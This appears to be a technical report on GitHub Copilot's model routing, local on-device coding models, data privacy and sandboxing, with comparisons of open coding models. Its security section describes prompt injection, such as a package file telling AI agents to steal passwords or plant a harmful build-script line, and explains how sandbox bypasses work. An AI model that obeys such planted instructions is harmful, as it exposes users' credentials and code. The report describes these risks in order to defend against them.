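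In the single workflow, one model does the whole task. In a cascade, a cheaper model writes a solution, and a quality gate either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model. In the critique workflow, one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises it once. Using a different family makes sense because closely related models may overlook the same mistakes.

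GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* explains that the system is meant to pick the simplest workflow likely to meet the need. The rename would therefore probably go to a single model. GitHub used beam search, rather than setting the thresholds by hand, to find the rules that gave the best trade-off between quality and cost. Beam search tries many variations, keeps the few best and varies those again.

The reviewing model has no tools and cannot change files. Every step has a time limit, and Copilot applies no changes if the workflow fails validation or the developer cancels it. These safeguards would be useful with a local model, which could spend a long time on an attempt that the gate then rejects.

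In September, HydraFusion was available on the Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans, and companies had to switch on preview features to use it. GitHub recommended it for substantial tasks that fit in a single opening prompt, and said it would improve longer conversations next. This limitation is a significant gap for local routing, because coding sessions often run to many turns and the cache matters most in long sessions.

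By November, GitHub was using the name Copilot Fusion. This is almost certainly HydraFusion renamed, although GitHub (2026) did not explicitly say so when it announced an expansion of Fusion on November 17. GitHub had warned that the name might change, and Fusion also chooses and coordinates several models. A screenshot in the announcement shows Fusion picking a single model for a small weather app, as HydraFusion's simplest workflow would.

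Fusion has at least three effort levels: Standard, High and Max. In November GitHub added MAI-Code-2 to Standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to High and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Max. It did not describe any of the three models as local.

### GitHub's tests against Claude Opus 5

GitHub compared HydraFusion with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks. These include DeepSWE, which has difficult tasks in large codebases, and CheckpointBench, which GitHub built internally from real Copilot sessions.

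| Benchmark | HydraFusion's score against Opus 5 | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67% |
| DeepSWE | 1.5 points lower | 36% |
| CheckpointBench | 0.1 points lower | 65% |

The costs include every draft, review, retry and switch to another model. All models ran at a medium reasoning level with the same tools and limits, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

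The quality gain on Terminal-Bench is the least well supported of these results. The 4.9-point difference amounts to between four and five of the 89 tasks. If both systems solved about 80% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points for single runs. GitHub also developed the routing rules on these same three benchmarks and reported the best configuration it found, which tends to inflate the score. It acknowledged that many models now do well on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and included DeepSWE partly for that reason. On DeepSWE, HydraFusion scored slightly lower than Opus 5 and saved much less.

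The savings are more convincing, since they are large on all three benchmarks. But Opus 5 is an expensive baseline. In GitHub's evaluation of its own harness, GPT models gave strong results at the lowest cost, while Claude Opus solved the most tasks but cost more. Users might therefore get some of HydraFusion's savings by picking a cheaper model. GitHub also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline, but its headline figures only use Opus 5.

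Fusion Max later solved 71.2% of tasks on the public Terminal-Bench 4.1 leaderboard, where the same rules apply to every agent. That was 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to GitHub, it cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2.

GitHub named no local model in any of these tests. The runs it describes for the Opus 5 comparison go up to August 25, six weeks before Microsoft announced the on-device version, so they almost certainly did not include it. A local model would make the first draft in a cascade even cheaper, but the draft would take longer and might be wrong more often.

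### A cascade in numbers

Whether a local first draft is worthwhile depends on how often the local model succeeds and how often the gate misjudges its work. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the local model completes correctly. The gate can make two kinds of mistake: it rejects a share *r* of the correct answers and accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones. The share of tasks that go on to the cloud is then:

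*e* = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *a*)

If *f* is the cost of the local attempt and the check, *C* the cost of a cloud attempt, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong local answer, the expected cost per task is:

cost = *f* + *e* · *C* + (1 − *p*) · *a* · *L*

GitHub has not published error rates for its gate, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose the local model completes 70% of tasks, close to the on-device version's score on SWE-Bench Verified. The gate rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks:

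- The local model solves 70. The gate accepts 63 of these and needlessly sends 7 to the cloud.
- The local model fails on 30. The gate catches 24 and lets 6 through.

So 31 tasks go to the cloud. If a cloud attempt costs $1, the local attempt and check cost $0.05, and a wrong answer costs $5 to find and repair, the expected cost is $0.05 + $0.31 + $0.30 = $0.66 per task. Nearly half of that comes from finding and repairing the six wrong answers the gate accepted.

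It would be unfair to compare this directly with $1 for the cloud, because the cloud model also fails sometimes. Suppose it solves 95% of the tasks that the local model can do and half of the rest. On its own, the cloud model would solve 81.5 of the 100 tasks. The cascade also solves about 82, made up of the 63 correct local answers that the gate accepts and nearly 19 of the 31 tasks sent to the cloud. It loses three tasks because the gate accepts a wrong answer where the cloud model would have succeeded, and gains about three that the local model gets right and the cloud model would have got wrong. A cascade can therefore match a stronger model, or even slightly beat it. In this example, it also cuts the cost of the models from $100 to $36.

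The result is much less favourable with harder tasks or a worse gate:

| Tasks the local model completes | Wrong answers the gate accepts | Model bill per 100 tasks | Solved by the cascade | Solved by the cloud alone | Loss per extra failure that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | $36 | 81.7% | 81.5% | – |
| 70% | 50% | $27 | 77.2% | 81.5% | $17 |
| 40% | 20% | $57 | 63.8% | 68.0% | $10 |
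| 40% | 50% | $39 | 54.8% | 68.0% | $5 |

In the second row, the careless gate lowers the bill by sending fewer tasks to the cloud. But about four more tasks in every 100 fail, and the saving disappears if each extra failure costs more than $17. A bug that takes a developer half an hour to track down could easily cost that much. A low bill may therefore mean only that the gate is missing many mistakes.

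Good tests work well as a gate. The project's existing tests would catch most errors in the rename, but a new feature may have no tests yet, in which case another model would have to judge the code by reading it.

The formula also leaves out time. The PC would spend nearly three minutes generating output for an average SWE-Bench Verified task, and in the first example the developer would then also have to wait for the cloud model in 31 of 100 cases. Sending obviously difficult tasks straight to the cloud would be better, so a cascade still needs a router that can judge difficulty fairly well.

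### Choosing a local model by hand

In the Copilot app, the user adds Windows ML as a model provider, and the app lists the models available to download. In mid-November, mniehaus found two and downloaded both. According to GitHub's documentation, models from an added provider appear in the same menu as the ones GitHub hosts, and the user can choose one for a session.

The Windows ML route is new, but Copilot could use local models well before October. GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* announced local model support in the command-line tool in April. (BYOK, or "bring your own key", means connecting an account with another model provider.) Developers set a few environment variables to connect Copilot CLI to a program such as Ollama, vLLM or Microsoft's Foundry Local. By October, the CLI could find Ollama's models without those variables.

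The Copilot app followed in June, when GitHub (2026) added support for Ollama, LM Studio and any other server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development program, has a similar feature in preview that is on by default, according to an October 22 update from GitHub (2026). The feature works even if the user isn't signed in to GitHub.

llama.cpp's server also accepts the OpenAI format, so someone with an AMD or Apple machine could perhaps run the on-device version with it and connect Copilot to that server, avoiding the Nvidia requirement in Visual Studio Code. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and the licence would have to allow it.

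GitHub says a local model for Copilot CLI must support tool requests and streaming (sending its output piece by piece). It also recommends a context window of at least 128K tokens. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash supports twice that, but only if the PC has enough memory for the cache. El Bruno suggests starting with 32,768 tokens, a quarter of the recommended minimum. That might be enough for a small edit, but a long agent session would soon run out of space.

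Copilot CLI's built-in helper agents, which explore the code, carry out subtasks and review changes, use the same provider as the main agent. Several of them can easily run at once in a data centre. On a PC, El Bruno recommends setting the local model to handle one request at a time to save memory. With that setting, the helpers would have to take turns.

If a developer selects a local model by hand and the provider settings are wrong, Copilot CLI shows an error and never silently switches to a GitHub-hosted model. Auto, however, can move work to the cloud by design. A developer whose code must not go to a cloud model should therefore select the local one explicitly, although other data can still leave the PC.

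In June, GitHub advised using the most capable cloud models for complex work and local models for "execution". A developer could follow this advice by having a cloud model plan a change and the on-device version make the edits. Starting a new session for the edits and pasting in only the plan would be best, because the PC would then process a few thousand tokens, which takes seconds, instead of the whole planning conversation.

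### Hybrid intelligence in Windows

Microsoft presents Copilot's router as part of a larger plan for Windows. Its October 7 blog post, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, lists routing, powerful local models and a fast runtime as the plan's components. Windows is supposed to provide these so that services such as GitHub can choose between the PC and the cloud. If the plan works, other developers could use the same components instead of building their own.

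The general Copilot assistant in Windows is also due to use local models. Microsoft says that, with the user's permission, it "will be able to" use information on the PC, take actions for the user and run some of its work locally. Microsoft also says users' tokens will go further, presumably because local work would not count towards their cloud allowance. A calendar question or a file search needs a much smaller model than a coding task, so the assistant could run in far less memory than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

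The plan also extends beyond the new Nvidia machines. On October 19, Bowden (2026) reported in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* that Microsoft would add features to Copilot+ PCs, its Windows PCs with a dedicated AI processor, that can run on the device or in the cloud. Many of these PCs have only 16 or 32 GB of memory. They may well get the new Windows features, but the coding model's 53 GB of weights will not fit in that memory.

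## Privacy, safety and containment when the agent runs on a PC

When a developer selects the on-device version, the model processes prompts and generates answers on the PC, but the rest of Copilot can still go online. It may send usage data to GitHub, run commands that use the internet, or pass work to a cloud model. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot CLI has a separate offline mode that the developer has to switch on.

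### What leaves the machine

In El Bruno's set-up, Copilot sent its prompts, including the contents of any opened files, to llama-server on the same computer. With the cloud version, the same text goes to Microsoft's Azure data centres.

| Data | Where it goes with the on-device version |
|---|---|
| Prompts, opened files and answers | Stay on the PC during local model calls |
| Sign-in | Goes to GitHub from the Copilot app; optional in Copilot CLI for people who connect their own model |
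| Telemetry (usage data) | Goes from Copilot CLI to GitHub, unless offline mode is on |
| Web requests and Git commands | Go to whichever server the command contacts |
| Work that Auto moves to the cloud | Goes to the cloud model, probably with the conversation so far |

GitHub says the Copilot app requires a GitHub account, even for someone who uses only their own model and has no Copilot plan. Copilot CLI doesn't require one, but Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* found that it sends telemetry and updates itself by default even without a sign-in. The review adds that GitHub may train models on the prompts and code of signed-in users on personal plans unless they opt out. It is unclear whether that includes sessions with a local model, so opting out is the safer choice for anyone concerned.

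Copilot resends the whole conversation, so a cloud model that takes over a session after an hour could receive files that only the local model had seen. Choosing the local model by hand avoids this, but the app uses GitHub's cloud by default, as mniehaus found, and the local and cloud versions share a name.

### Working offline

GitHub documents an offline mode for Copilot CLI. With the on-device version, the set-up would be roughly this:

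1. While connected, download the weights and install llama.cpp.
2. Start llama-server, which makes the model available at an address on the PC.
3. Set `COPILOT_PROVIDER_BASE_URL` to that address and `COPILOT_MODEL` to the model's name.
4. Set `COPILOT_OFFLINE` to `true` and start the CLI.

According to GitHub, the CLI then sends no telemetry and communicates only with the chosen model provider. If that provider runs on a remote server, prompts and code still go there, so GitHub promises full isolation only when the model is local or in the same isolated network. Nobody seems to have published a test of these steps with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and GitHub does not appear to offer an equivalent mode for the app.

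Offline mode controls the CLI's own connections. If the model generates the command `npm install`, the CLI starts npm, a separate program that downloads packages from the internet. Nothing in GitHub's description suggests that offline mode would block those downloads. A developer who needs to be sure the agent stays offline has to block network access for its commands too, or disconnect the PC.

### Why a local agent can still do damage

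Copilot can run commands the model generates on the developer's PC, wherever the model itself runs. Without a sandbox, those commands can reach the same files, networks and credentials as the user's own account, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. On a typical developer's PC, that includes other projects and the keys to company servers.

Some damage would come from plain mistakes. According to 송, Microsoft acknowledges that small errors in a model's output can produce wrong identifiers or broken tool requests. A broken request usually fails, but if the agent gets a folder name wrong while clearing out old build files, it may delete the wrong folder.

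Another danger is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. For example, a file in a downloaded package might contain an instruction for AI agents to find the user's passwords and post them to a website. Local models are vulnerable too, so the passwords could leave the PC even when no cloud model is involved.

Brethof AI found that Copilot CLI prompts the user to confirm that they trust a folder, then prompts again for permission before it first changes files or runs commands. These prompts help, but a long task can involve dozens of commands, and people get used to clicking "yes". A sandbox limits what a command can do even if nobody has read the command closely.

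### Microsoft Execution Containers

Copilot's local sandbox uses Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft announced at Build in June, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. A program such as Copilot gives MXC a policy listing what a command may access. MXC translates the policy into operating system controls on files, the network and the user interface, including the clipboard.

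On Windows, Copilot uses an MXC method called ProcessContainer, which restricts a command while it runs on the same copy of Windows as everything else. MXC also supports small virtual machines, which isolate a command more strongly but use more resources.

Early versions of MXC had serious gaps. A copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms warns that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should rely on MXC as a security boundary yet. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (demondelap1ace, 2026) reports that the June preview silently ignored some rules. On Windows, it could not block particular paths or filter connections by host. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an August summary by dsebastien, recommended treating it as protection against accidents, which seems a fair description of that version.

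The first stable release came in October, according to dsebastien. On October 7, GitHub (2026) made local sandboxing generally available in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and Visual Studio Code sessions that use Agent Host. GitHub now calls it a "secure execution boundary", and its instructions cover blocked paths and host rules, so Microsoft has probably fixed at least some of the gaps. But GitHub mentions no outside security test in either the announcement or the instructions. Until researchers publish one, it would be unwise to run code known to be hostile in this sandbox on a PC that holds valuable data.

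### What the sandbox allows

The sandbox works the same way with local and cloud models. As GitHub puts it, "Model execution and tool isolation are separate concerns." The sandbox costs nothing extra, but a developer has to turn it on in Copilot CLI with `/sandbox enable`, after which it stays on for later sessions. It requires Windows 11 25H2 or 26H1 with particular updates.

These are the CLI's defaults, according to GitHub:

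| Resource | Default access for sandboxed commands |
|---|---|
| Current working folder and temporary folders | Read and write |
| The repository's Git metadata | Read and write |
| The rest of the repository, above the working folder | Read only |
| Selected system and developer-tool folders | Read only, though some build and package caches are writable |
| Other files, including most of the home folder | Blocked |
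| Internet | Allowed |
| Local network | Blocked |
| Git and GitHub logins | Usable, but hidden from the command |

The internet setting matters most for privacy. By default, a sandboxed command can read the project and connect to outside servers, so a successful prompt injection could still upload the code. The defaults therefore protect the rest of the PC much better than they protect the project. In June, MXC's own policy format blocked the network by default. GitHub presumably chose to allow access because many programming tasks involve downloading packages. Someone who picked a local model to keep code private should turn internet access off, or allow only the hosts the work needs.

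Logins are better protected because a sandboxed command gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the real Git or GitHub credential. When the command makes a web request, a proxy on the PC inserts the real credential, but only for approved addresses, so a stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. Developers can hide other secrets the same way if they are in environment variables, but not if they are in credential files. On Windows, hiding these other secrets requires allowing access to the local network, which also lets commands reach other machines on it.

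The sandbox also doesn't make the agent's code safe to run later. If a prompt injection leads the agent to add a harmful line to a build script, the line runs with full access when the developer builds the project outside the sandbox, so developers still have to review the changes first.

### Who can switch it off

By default, when the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot may offer to run it again with broader access. If the developer approves, the command runs without the credential proxy and may have access to real passwords. The developer can also turn the sandbox off for the session or permanently, unless company settings prevent it.

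Companies can make the sandbox compulsory. GitHub described central control through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices, and similar products. But if the company's policy permits bypasses, a developer can still disable a compulsory sandbox for the current session. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to forbid bypasses as well. The `/sandbox status` command shows whether the sandbox is in use.

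GitHub also offers cloud sandboxes, temporary Linux machines that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the June preview, an hour with 8 GiB of memory would have cost about 17 cents. A runaway command there can't touch files that exist only on the developer's PC. But the project has to be in the cloud too, so a developer who chose a local model to keep code on the PC would lose that benefit.

### The safety tests and the missing filters

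Microsoft's August model card lists three sets of security tests: CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo. They are meant to assess how well the model withstands security threats and avoids writing vulnerable code. The card includes no scores for them. According to the card, Microsoft ran further safety evaluations through "production model APIs with safety classifiers and filters applied".

A classifier of this kind is a separate system that checks text for harmful content. Tests that include it measure the whole service, so they don't show how the model behaves alone. The service could pass even if the model wrote something harmful, as long as the classifier blocked it.

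GitHub says its cloud service checks prompts and answers for harmful or offensive content and, when the setting is on, for matches with public code. Text that never reaches GitHub can't go through those checks. Copilot could run similar filters on the PC, but neither Microsoft nor GitHub appears to have said that it does, so it is safer to assume that the on-device version has no filters. For a company, losing public-code matching may matter more than losing the offensive-content filter, because copied code can bring licence obligations.

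Microsoft filtered harmful material out of the training text and trained the model to give safer responses, and the downloaded copy keeps the effects of both. However, compression changes the weights, and Microsoft seems to have published no separate safety results for the compressed version. Microsoft's October 7 update reports only that its coding performance is comparable on two benchmarks.

Those benchmarks are a poor substitute for safety tests. Code can pass every test in a project and still let an attacker into its database. Compression may also harm refusals and coding ability to different degrees. If Microsoft calibrated the compression mostly on ordinary programming work, the sample would have contained few harmful requests, and so little information about which weights matter for refusing them. The effect could be negligible, but only a test would show that. Microsoft could run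 its three security benchmarks on both versions with the filters off and publish the scores.

GitHub has been more open about Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model that it hosts. It warns that the model may be less aligned than others in Copilot and more likely to produce harmful content, and it tells customers to do their own evaluations before enabling it, even though GitHub's filters apply. A similar notice would be useful for the on-device version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which probably runs without those filters.

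### When local running is worth it

The best reason to run the model locally is that some code can't be sent to an outside service. Microsoft's *AI-Assisted Development powered by Local Models* (2025) gives sensitive projects and regulated industries as examples, and a later Microsoft post adds trade secrets and classified sites with no internet connection. When the model runs locally, no cloud provider receives the prompts, so the company doesn't have to trust a provider's promises about storing them or training on them.

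For many other companies, the gain is smaller. In July, GitHub listed agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic keep no data from most Copilot requests. Exceptions include Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic keeps prompts and answers to detect harmful use. Microsoft's own cloud model runs on Azure within GitHub's part of the service. If a company's rules allow these arrangements, keeping the code on a PC may add little protection.

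As a middle option, GitHub suggests that regulated companies send Copilot's model requests through their own cloud account or internal gateway. This can satisfy a rule about where data may go without giving every developer a 128 GB PC, and it lets the company monitor model use in one place. With local models, prompts and generated code are spread across laptops, which can be lost or stolen.

A site with no internet connection can't use an outside cloud service, so even a somewhat weaker local model could be valuable there. Staff would have to carry in the 53 GB of weights, llama.cpp, Copilot CLI and every package the project needs, and repeat the process for updates. They would also need a licence that lets them copy the weights to those machines.

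## Other coding models that run on a PC

Developers can run a local coding model on a PC with less than 128 GB of memory. The strongest alternative to the on-device version is probably Qwen3.8-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which takes up about 18 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight and runs on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Microsoft chose this model for its program Foundry Local, and Meswani shows it working with GitHub Copilot. Nobody appears to have compared the two models in the same harness, so it is unclear which writes better code.

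| Model | Parameters (active) | Size on disk | Memory needed | Licence | Coding score and harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B (all) | about 7 GB | 16 GB | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26B (4B) | 18 GB | over 24 GB | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 27B (all) | 5.9 GB | ordinary laptop | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B (all) | 18 GB | 24 GB | open weights | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 63.4%, Terminus |
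| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B (all) | 18 GB | 24 GB, or 32 GB for full context | Apache 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 73.0%, Terminus |
| Flint | 40B (2.5B) | about 22 GB | from 32 GB | Apache 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro v2: 89.7%, mini-swe-agent |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, on-device | 138B (5B) | 53 GB | over 120 GB | shown before download | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 66.3%, Copilot |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B (10B) | 65 GB | 128 GB | Apache 2.0 | – |
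| GLM-5.3-Flash, 2-bit | 320B (18B) | 109 GB | 128 GB | MIT | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 84.3%, harness not given |

The sizes of 7 GB and 22 GB are estimates at 4.5 bits per weight. Microsoft measured its model's score on the compressed weights that people download, while most of the other scores in the table are for full-precision models. A 2-bit copy of GLM-5.3-Flash may well score below 84.3%.

Most of the rivals have a clear advantage in their MIT or Apache 2.0 licences. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) describes these as standard open terms with no restriction on commercial use. A company can therefore use these models in any harness, whereas with Microsoft's model it would first have to work out whether the terms allow that.

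### Models for ordinary laptops

Google's Gemma 4 12B is the smallest model here that is worth considering for coding. According to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026), it needs 16 GB of RAM, and Google claims benchmark results close to those of the 26B version. The 26B is a mixture of experts that uses only 4 billion parameters per token, so at the same precision it reads a third as much data per token as the 12B and should write faster. The comparison site firstpick lists the 26B at about 18 GB in 4-bit form.

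Kilo's *The Best Local Coding Models for Any Setup* recommends Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, for 24 GB of memory. That advice predates Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August with the same number of parameters. According to Qwen's model card, scores rose from 63.4% to 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 13.3% to 42.2% on DeepSWE 1.1. Meta released a competitor the same month, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, but it scored only 51.7% on Terminal-Bench in tests by Alibaba, Qwen's developer. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* advises caution about a company's figures for a rival's model.

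Most laptops can't spare 18 GB for a model, and Bonsai 27B is an attempt to fit Qwen3.6-27B into much less. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a "ternary" version in which each weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. A weight with three possible values takes about 1.58 bits to store, and a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights would add 0.125 bits per weight, which gives the advertised 1.71. A second version allows only −1 and +1 and takes up 3.9 GB, small enough for a recent iPhone.

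| PrismML's test results | Qwen3.6-27B | Ternary, 5.9 GB | 1-bit, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Agentic work and tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |

PrismML emphasizes that coding ability barely declined, but its coding tests are short, self-contained problems. A coding agent depends just as much on tool requests, and in tests of those the ternary version lost 6 points and the 1-bit version lost 14. An agent makes dozens of these requests in one task, so Bonsai is probably better for questions about code than for long unattended edits.

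Flint, which the American start-up Recursive released in October, is designed for speed. It has 40 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion per token. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports more than 150 tokens per second for short contexts on a 64 GB RTX Spark PC, a machine too small for Microsoft's model. Flint's 4-bit version scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit original across Recursive's benchmarks, so compression seems to have reduced its performance only slightly. A build of the updated Flint 1.1 needs at least 32 GB of graphics memory, according to Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026). Recursive advises users to split complex tasks into smaller ones and give explicit instructions, because Flint may need more guidance than the large cloud models.

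### Models that also need about 128 GB

GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 26, has the best published score in this class. Its 320 billion parameters take up 642 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a 128 GB machine only after very heavy compression. In *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*, Morishige (2026) tried three compressed builds on a DGX Spark.

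The 2-bit build used 110 of the machine's 121 GiB of usable memory and generated 17.7 tokens per second. The 3-bit build loaded but left only 1 GiB free. The 1-bit build was 14% smaller than the 2-bit build but only 5% faster.

Morishige found that the 2-bit build solved all five programming problems, passing all 49 tests. In a small repository with three planted bugs, it read the files, made the edits and ran the tests in 72 seconds. But it failed a test that required picking the right tool from more than 40, which could be a problem in a harness with a long tool list.

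The amount of reasoning mattered far more than the number of bits. At the default reasoning setting, the model took 29 minutes to do ten short Japanese tasks, and on one of them it used all 16,384 allowed tokens before writing an answer. At the lowest setting, the same tasks took 98 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. Lowering the setting did not change the 2-bit build's programming results either.

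The on-device version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is much more practical on a Windows PC than GLM-5.3-Flash. It peaks at 75.5 GB of memory, whereas GLM would take nearly all the memory available. It is also faster. A task of 17,000 tokens would take about 5.5 minutes at Microsoft's speed for its model, compared with about 16 minutes at Morishige's speed for GLM. Someone who can dedicate a machine to the model might still prefer GLM for difficult work.

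DeepSeek V4 Flash is the other large option. It has 284 billion parameters, and MindStudio's *How to Run DeepSeek V4 Flash Locally* reports that further training raised its score on a coding benchmark from roughly 7% to 54%. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* (2026) describes an early August list that recommends the model for a single DGX Spark, at 26 tokens per second with a million tokens of context. noze checked the recipes and found that the two figures come from different conditions. The speed is from a test with 256 tokens of output, and nobody had documented a run with the full million tokens of context. The list also predates GLM-5.3-Flash.

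Qwen3.5-122B is closer in size to Microsoft's model, and firstpick named it the best model that fits in 128 GB. It is several months older than the other two, but its 65 GB of weights leave plenty of memory free.

Edge0-145B, from November 12, looks like the most direct competitor, with 145 billion parameters and about 10 billion active. Edge0 (2026) reports more than 80 tokens per second and a peak of 29 GB of memory on a laptop. The 29 GB may count only the memory that the graphics processor uses, because the same post describes about 40 GB of experts in system memory and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on the SSD. If other people's tests confirm the speed, Edge0's method of moving experts between three kinds of storage could make models of this size practical on much cheaper machines.

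The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, are too big to run on a single PC. Qwen3.8-Max would take up 900 GB even at 3 bits per weight.

### A large sparse model or a small dense one

Qwen3.8-27B at its original 16 bits is also about 53 GB, according to *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the page for a compressed build. The same disk space can hold 138 billion weights at about 3 bits each or 27 billion at 16 bits. People usually run the dense Qwen model at 4 or 8 bits, which saves memory and makes it faster.

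Qwen's published dimensions imply a KV cache of about 17 GB at its full context of 262,144 tokens. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep keys and values for the whole text, each with four key-value heads of size 256. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

| Model | Weights | Weights plus full context | Weights read per token | Ceiling at 300 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
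| On-device version, about 3 bits | 53 GB | 75.5 GB (measured) | 2–4 GB | 82–155 tokens per second |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 4 bits | 18 GB | 35 GB | 18 GB | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits | 27 GB | 44 GB | 27 GB | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16 bits | 53 GB | 70 GB | 53 GB | 6 |

The ceilings leave out the KV cache and speculative decoding, but the sparse model is still much faster on an RTX Spark PC, where memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. The older Qwen3.6 models show the same pattern on a DGX Spark. In the list noze examined, the 27-billion-parameter dense model runs at 33 tokens per second and a 35-billion-parameter sparse model runs at 81.

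Moving from 8 bits to 4 recovers some of the speed. A test on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, measured a gain of 30 to 34% with 16 prompts running at once. A single user might gain more, because each read of the weights then serves only one prompt.

An RTX 5090 gaming card has only 32 GB of memory, but that memory is much faster than the memory in an RTX Spark PC. Microsoft's model doesn't fit on the card. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B does, and it writes 80.6 tokens per second, or 155.8 with speculative decoding, according to its page. Microsoft's sparse model is therefore the better match for a PC with a lot of fairly slow memory, and the dense Qwen model for a PC with a small amount of fast memory.

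The dense model also leaves more room for context. Meswani gives a limit of 64K tokens on a 24 GB card, which agrees with the estimate above (18 GB of weights and 4.3 GB of cache). The full context should need 35 GB, but Meswani says it fits in 32 GB, presumably because Foundry Local also compresses the cache. A 128 GB machine has far more space than one person needs. A forum post about another 4-bit build, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, reports room for 2.56 million tokens, enough for two conversations of a million tokens each.

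Quality is harder to judge. In the same post, the dense model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by only 0.57 percentage points at 4 bits. That is weak evidence of how well it handles long coding tasks, but 4 bits is much safer than 3.

Microsoft's sparse model has five times as many parameters as Qwen's dense one to store knowledge of libraries and languages, though it uses fewer at a time. A rule of thumb estimates the size of an equally capable dense model as the square root of total parameters times active parameters. For Microsoft's model that is √(138 × 5), or about 26 billion, almost exactly Qwen's size. But the rule is crude. It gives 10 billion for Flint, which Recursive says rivals dense models of 25 to 40 billion. Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in design, as Qwen's improvement between its April and August generations suggests.

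Qwen3.8 would probably also use more tokens per task, because it reasons at its highest setting by default, while Microsoft trained its model to be brief. Even if both used 8,600 tokens on a task, the 4-bit Qwen model would need more than eight minutes at its maximum speed of 17 tokens per second, compared with 2.8 minutes for the on-device version of Microsoft's model. The Qwen team warns that lowering the reasoning setting may not help, because a model that analyses less can fail more often and have to try again.

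### Scores from different harnesses

Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 66.3% for the on-device version, a lead of about six of the 89 tasks. But Alibaba ran the test in the Terminus harness and Microsoft ran it in Copilot. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2. A difference of that size between harnesses could cancel most of Qwen's lead or nearly double it.

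Scores for the same model can differ even more. Alibaba Cloud reports 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-Bench Verified. A user reports 90.0% for an official 8-bit copy of the model in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, in a post titled *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*. The on-device version's 70.8% is below both, but nobody has run it under either set of conditions.

In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka prefers to run Qwen models in Qwen-Code, Alibaba's own harness, partly because the models' developers optimized them for it. He also cites an Nvidia paper in which a small Qwen model did best in that harness. Qwen3.8-27B may therefore lose some of its lead when it runs in Copilot.

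Flint's score of 89.7%, which *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026) also reports, can't be reliably compared with Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, because Flint's score is for version 2 of the benchmark. Alibaba's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6 is also unreliable, because Alibaba corrected faulty tasks in its own copy of the benchmark but used the official Opus score, which was earned without those corrections.

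### What people found when they tried local models

Visual Studio Magazine's *Using Local AI to Cut Copilot Usage-Based Billing Shock* describes a trial from June on a gaming laptop with 32 GB of RAM and an 8 GB graphics card. The writer wanted to save Copilot credits after GitHub began charging by usage. The first test used a small to-do app with one planted bug, a function that counted unfinished items as finished.

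| Model | Result on the bug | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, local | Correct | 17 seconds |
| Qwen3 8B, local | Correct | 2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 4B, local | Fixed the wrong line | 13 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, local | Timed out | 16 minutes |
| Copilot, cloud | Correct | 13 seconds |

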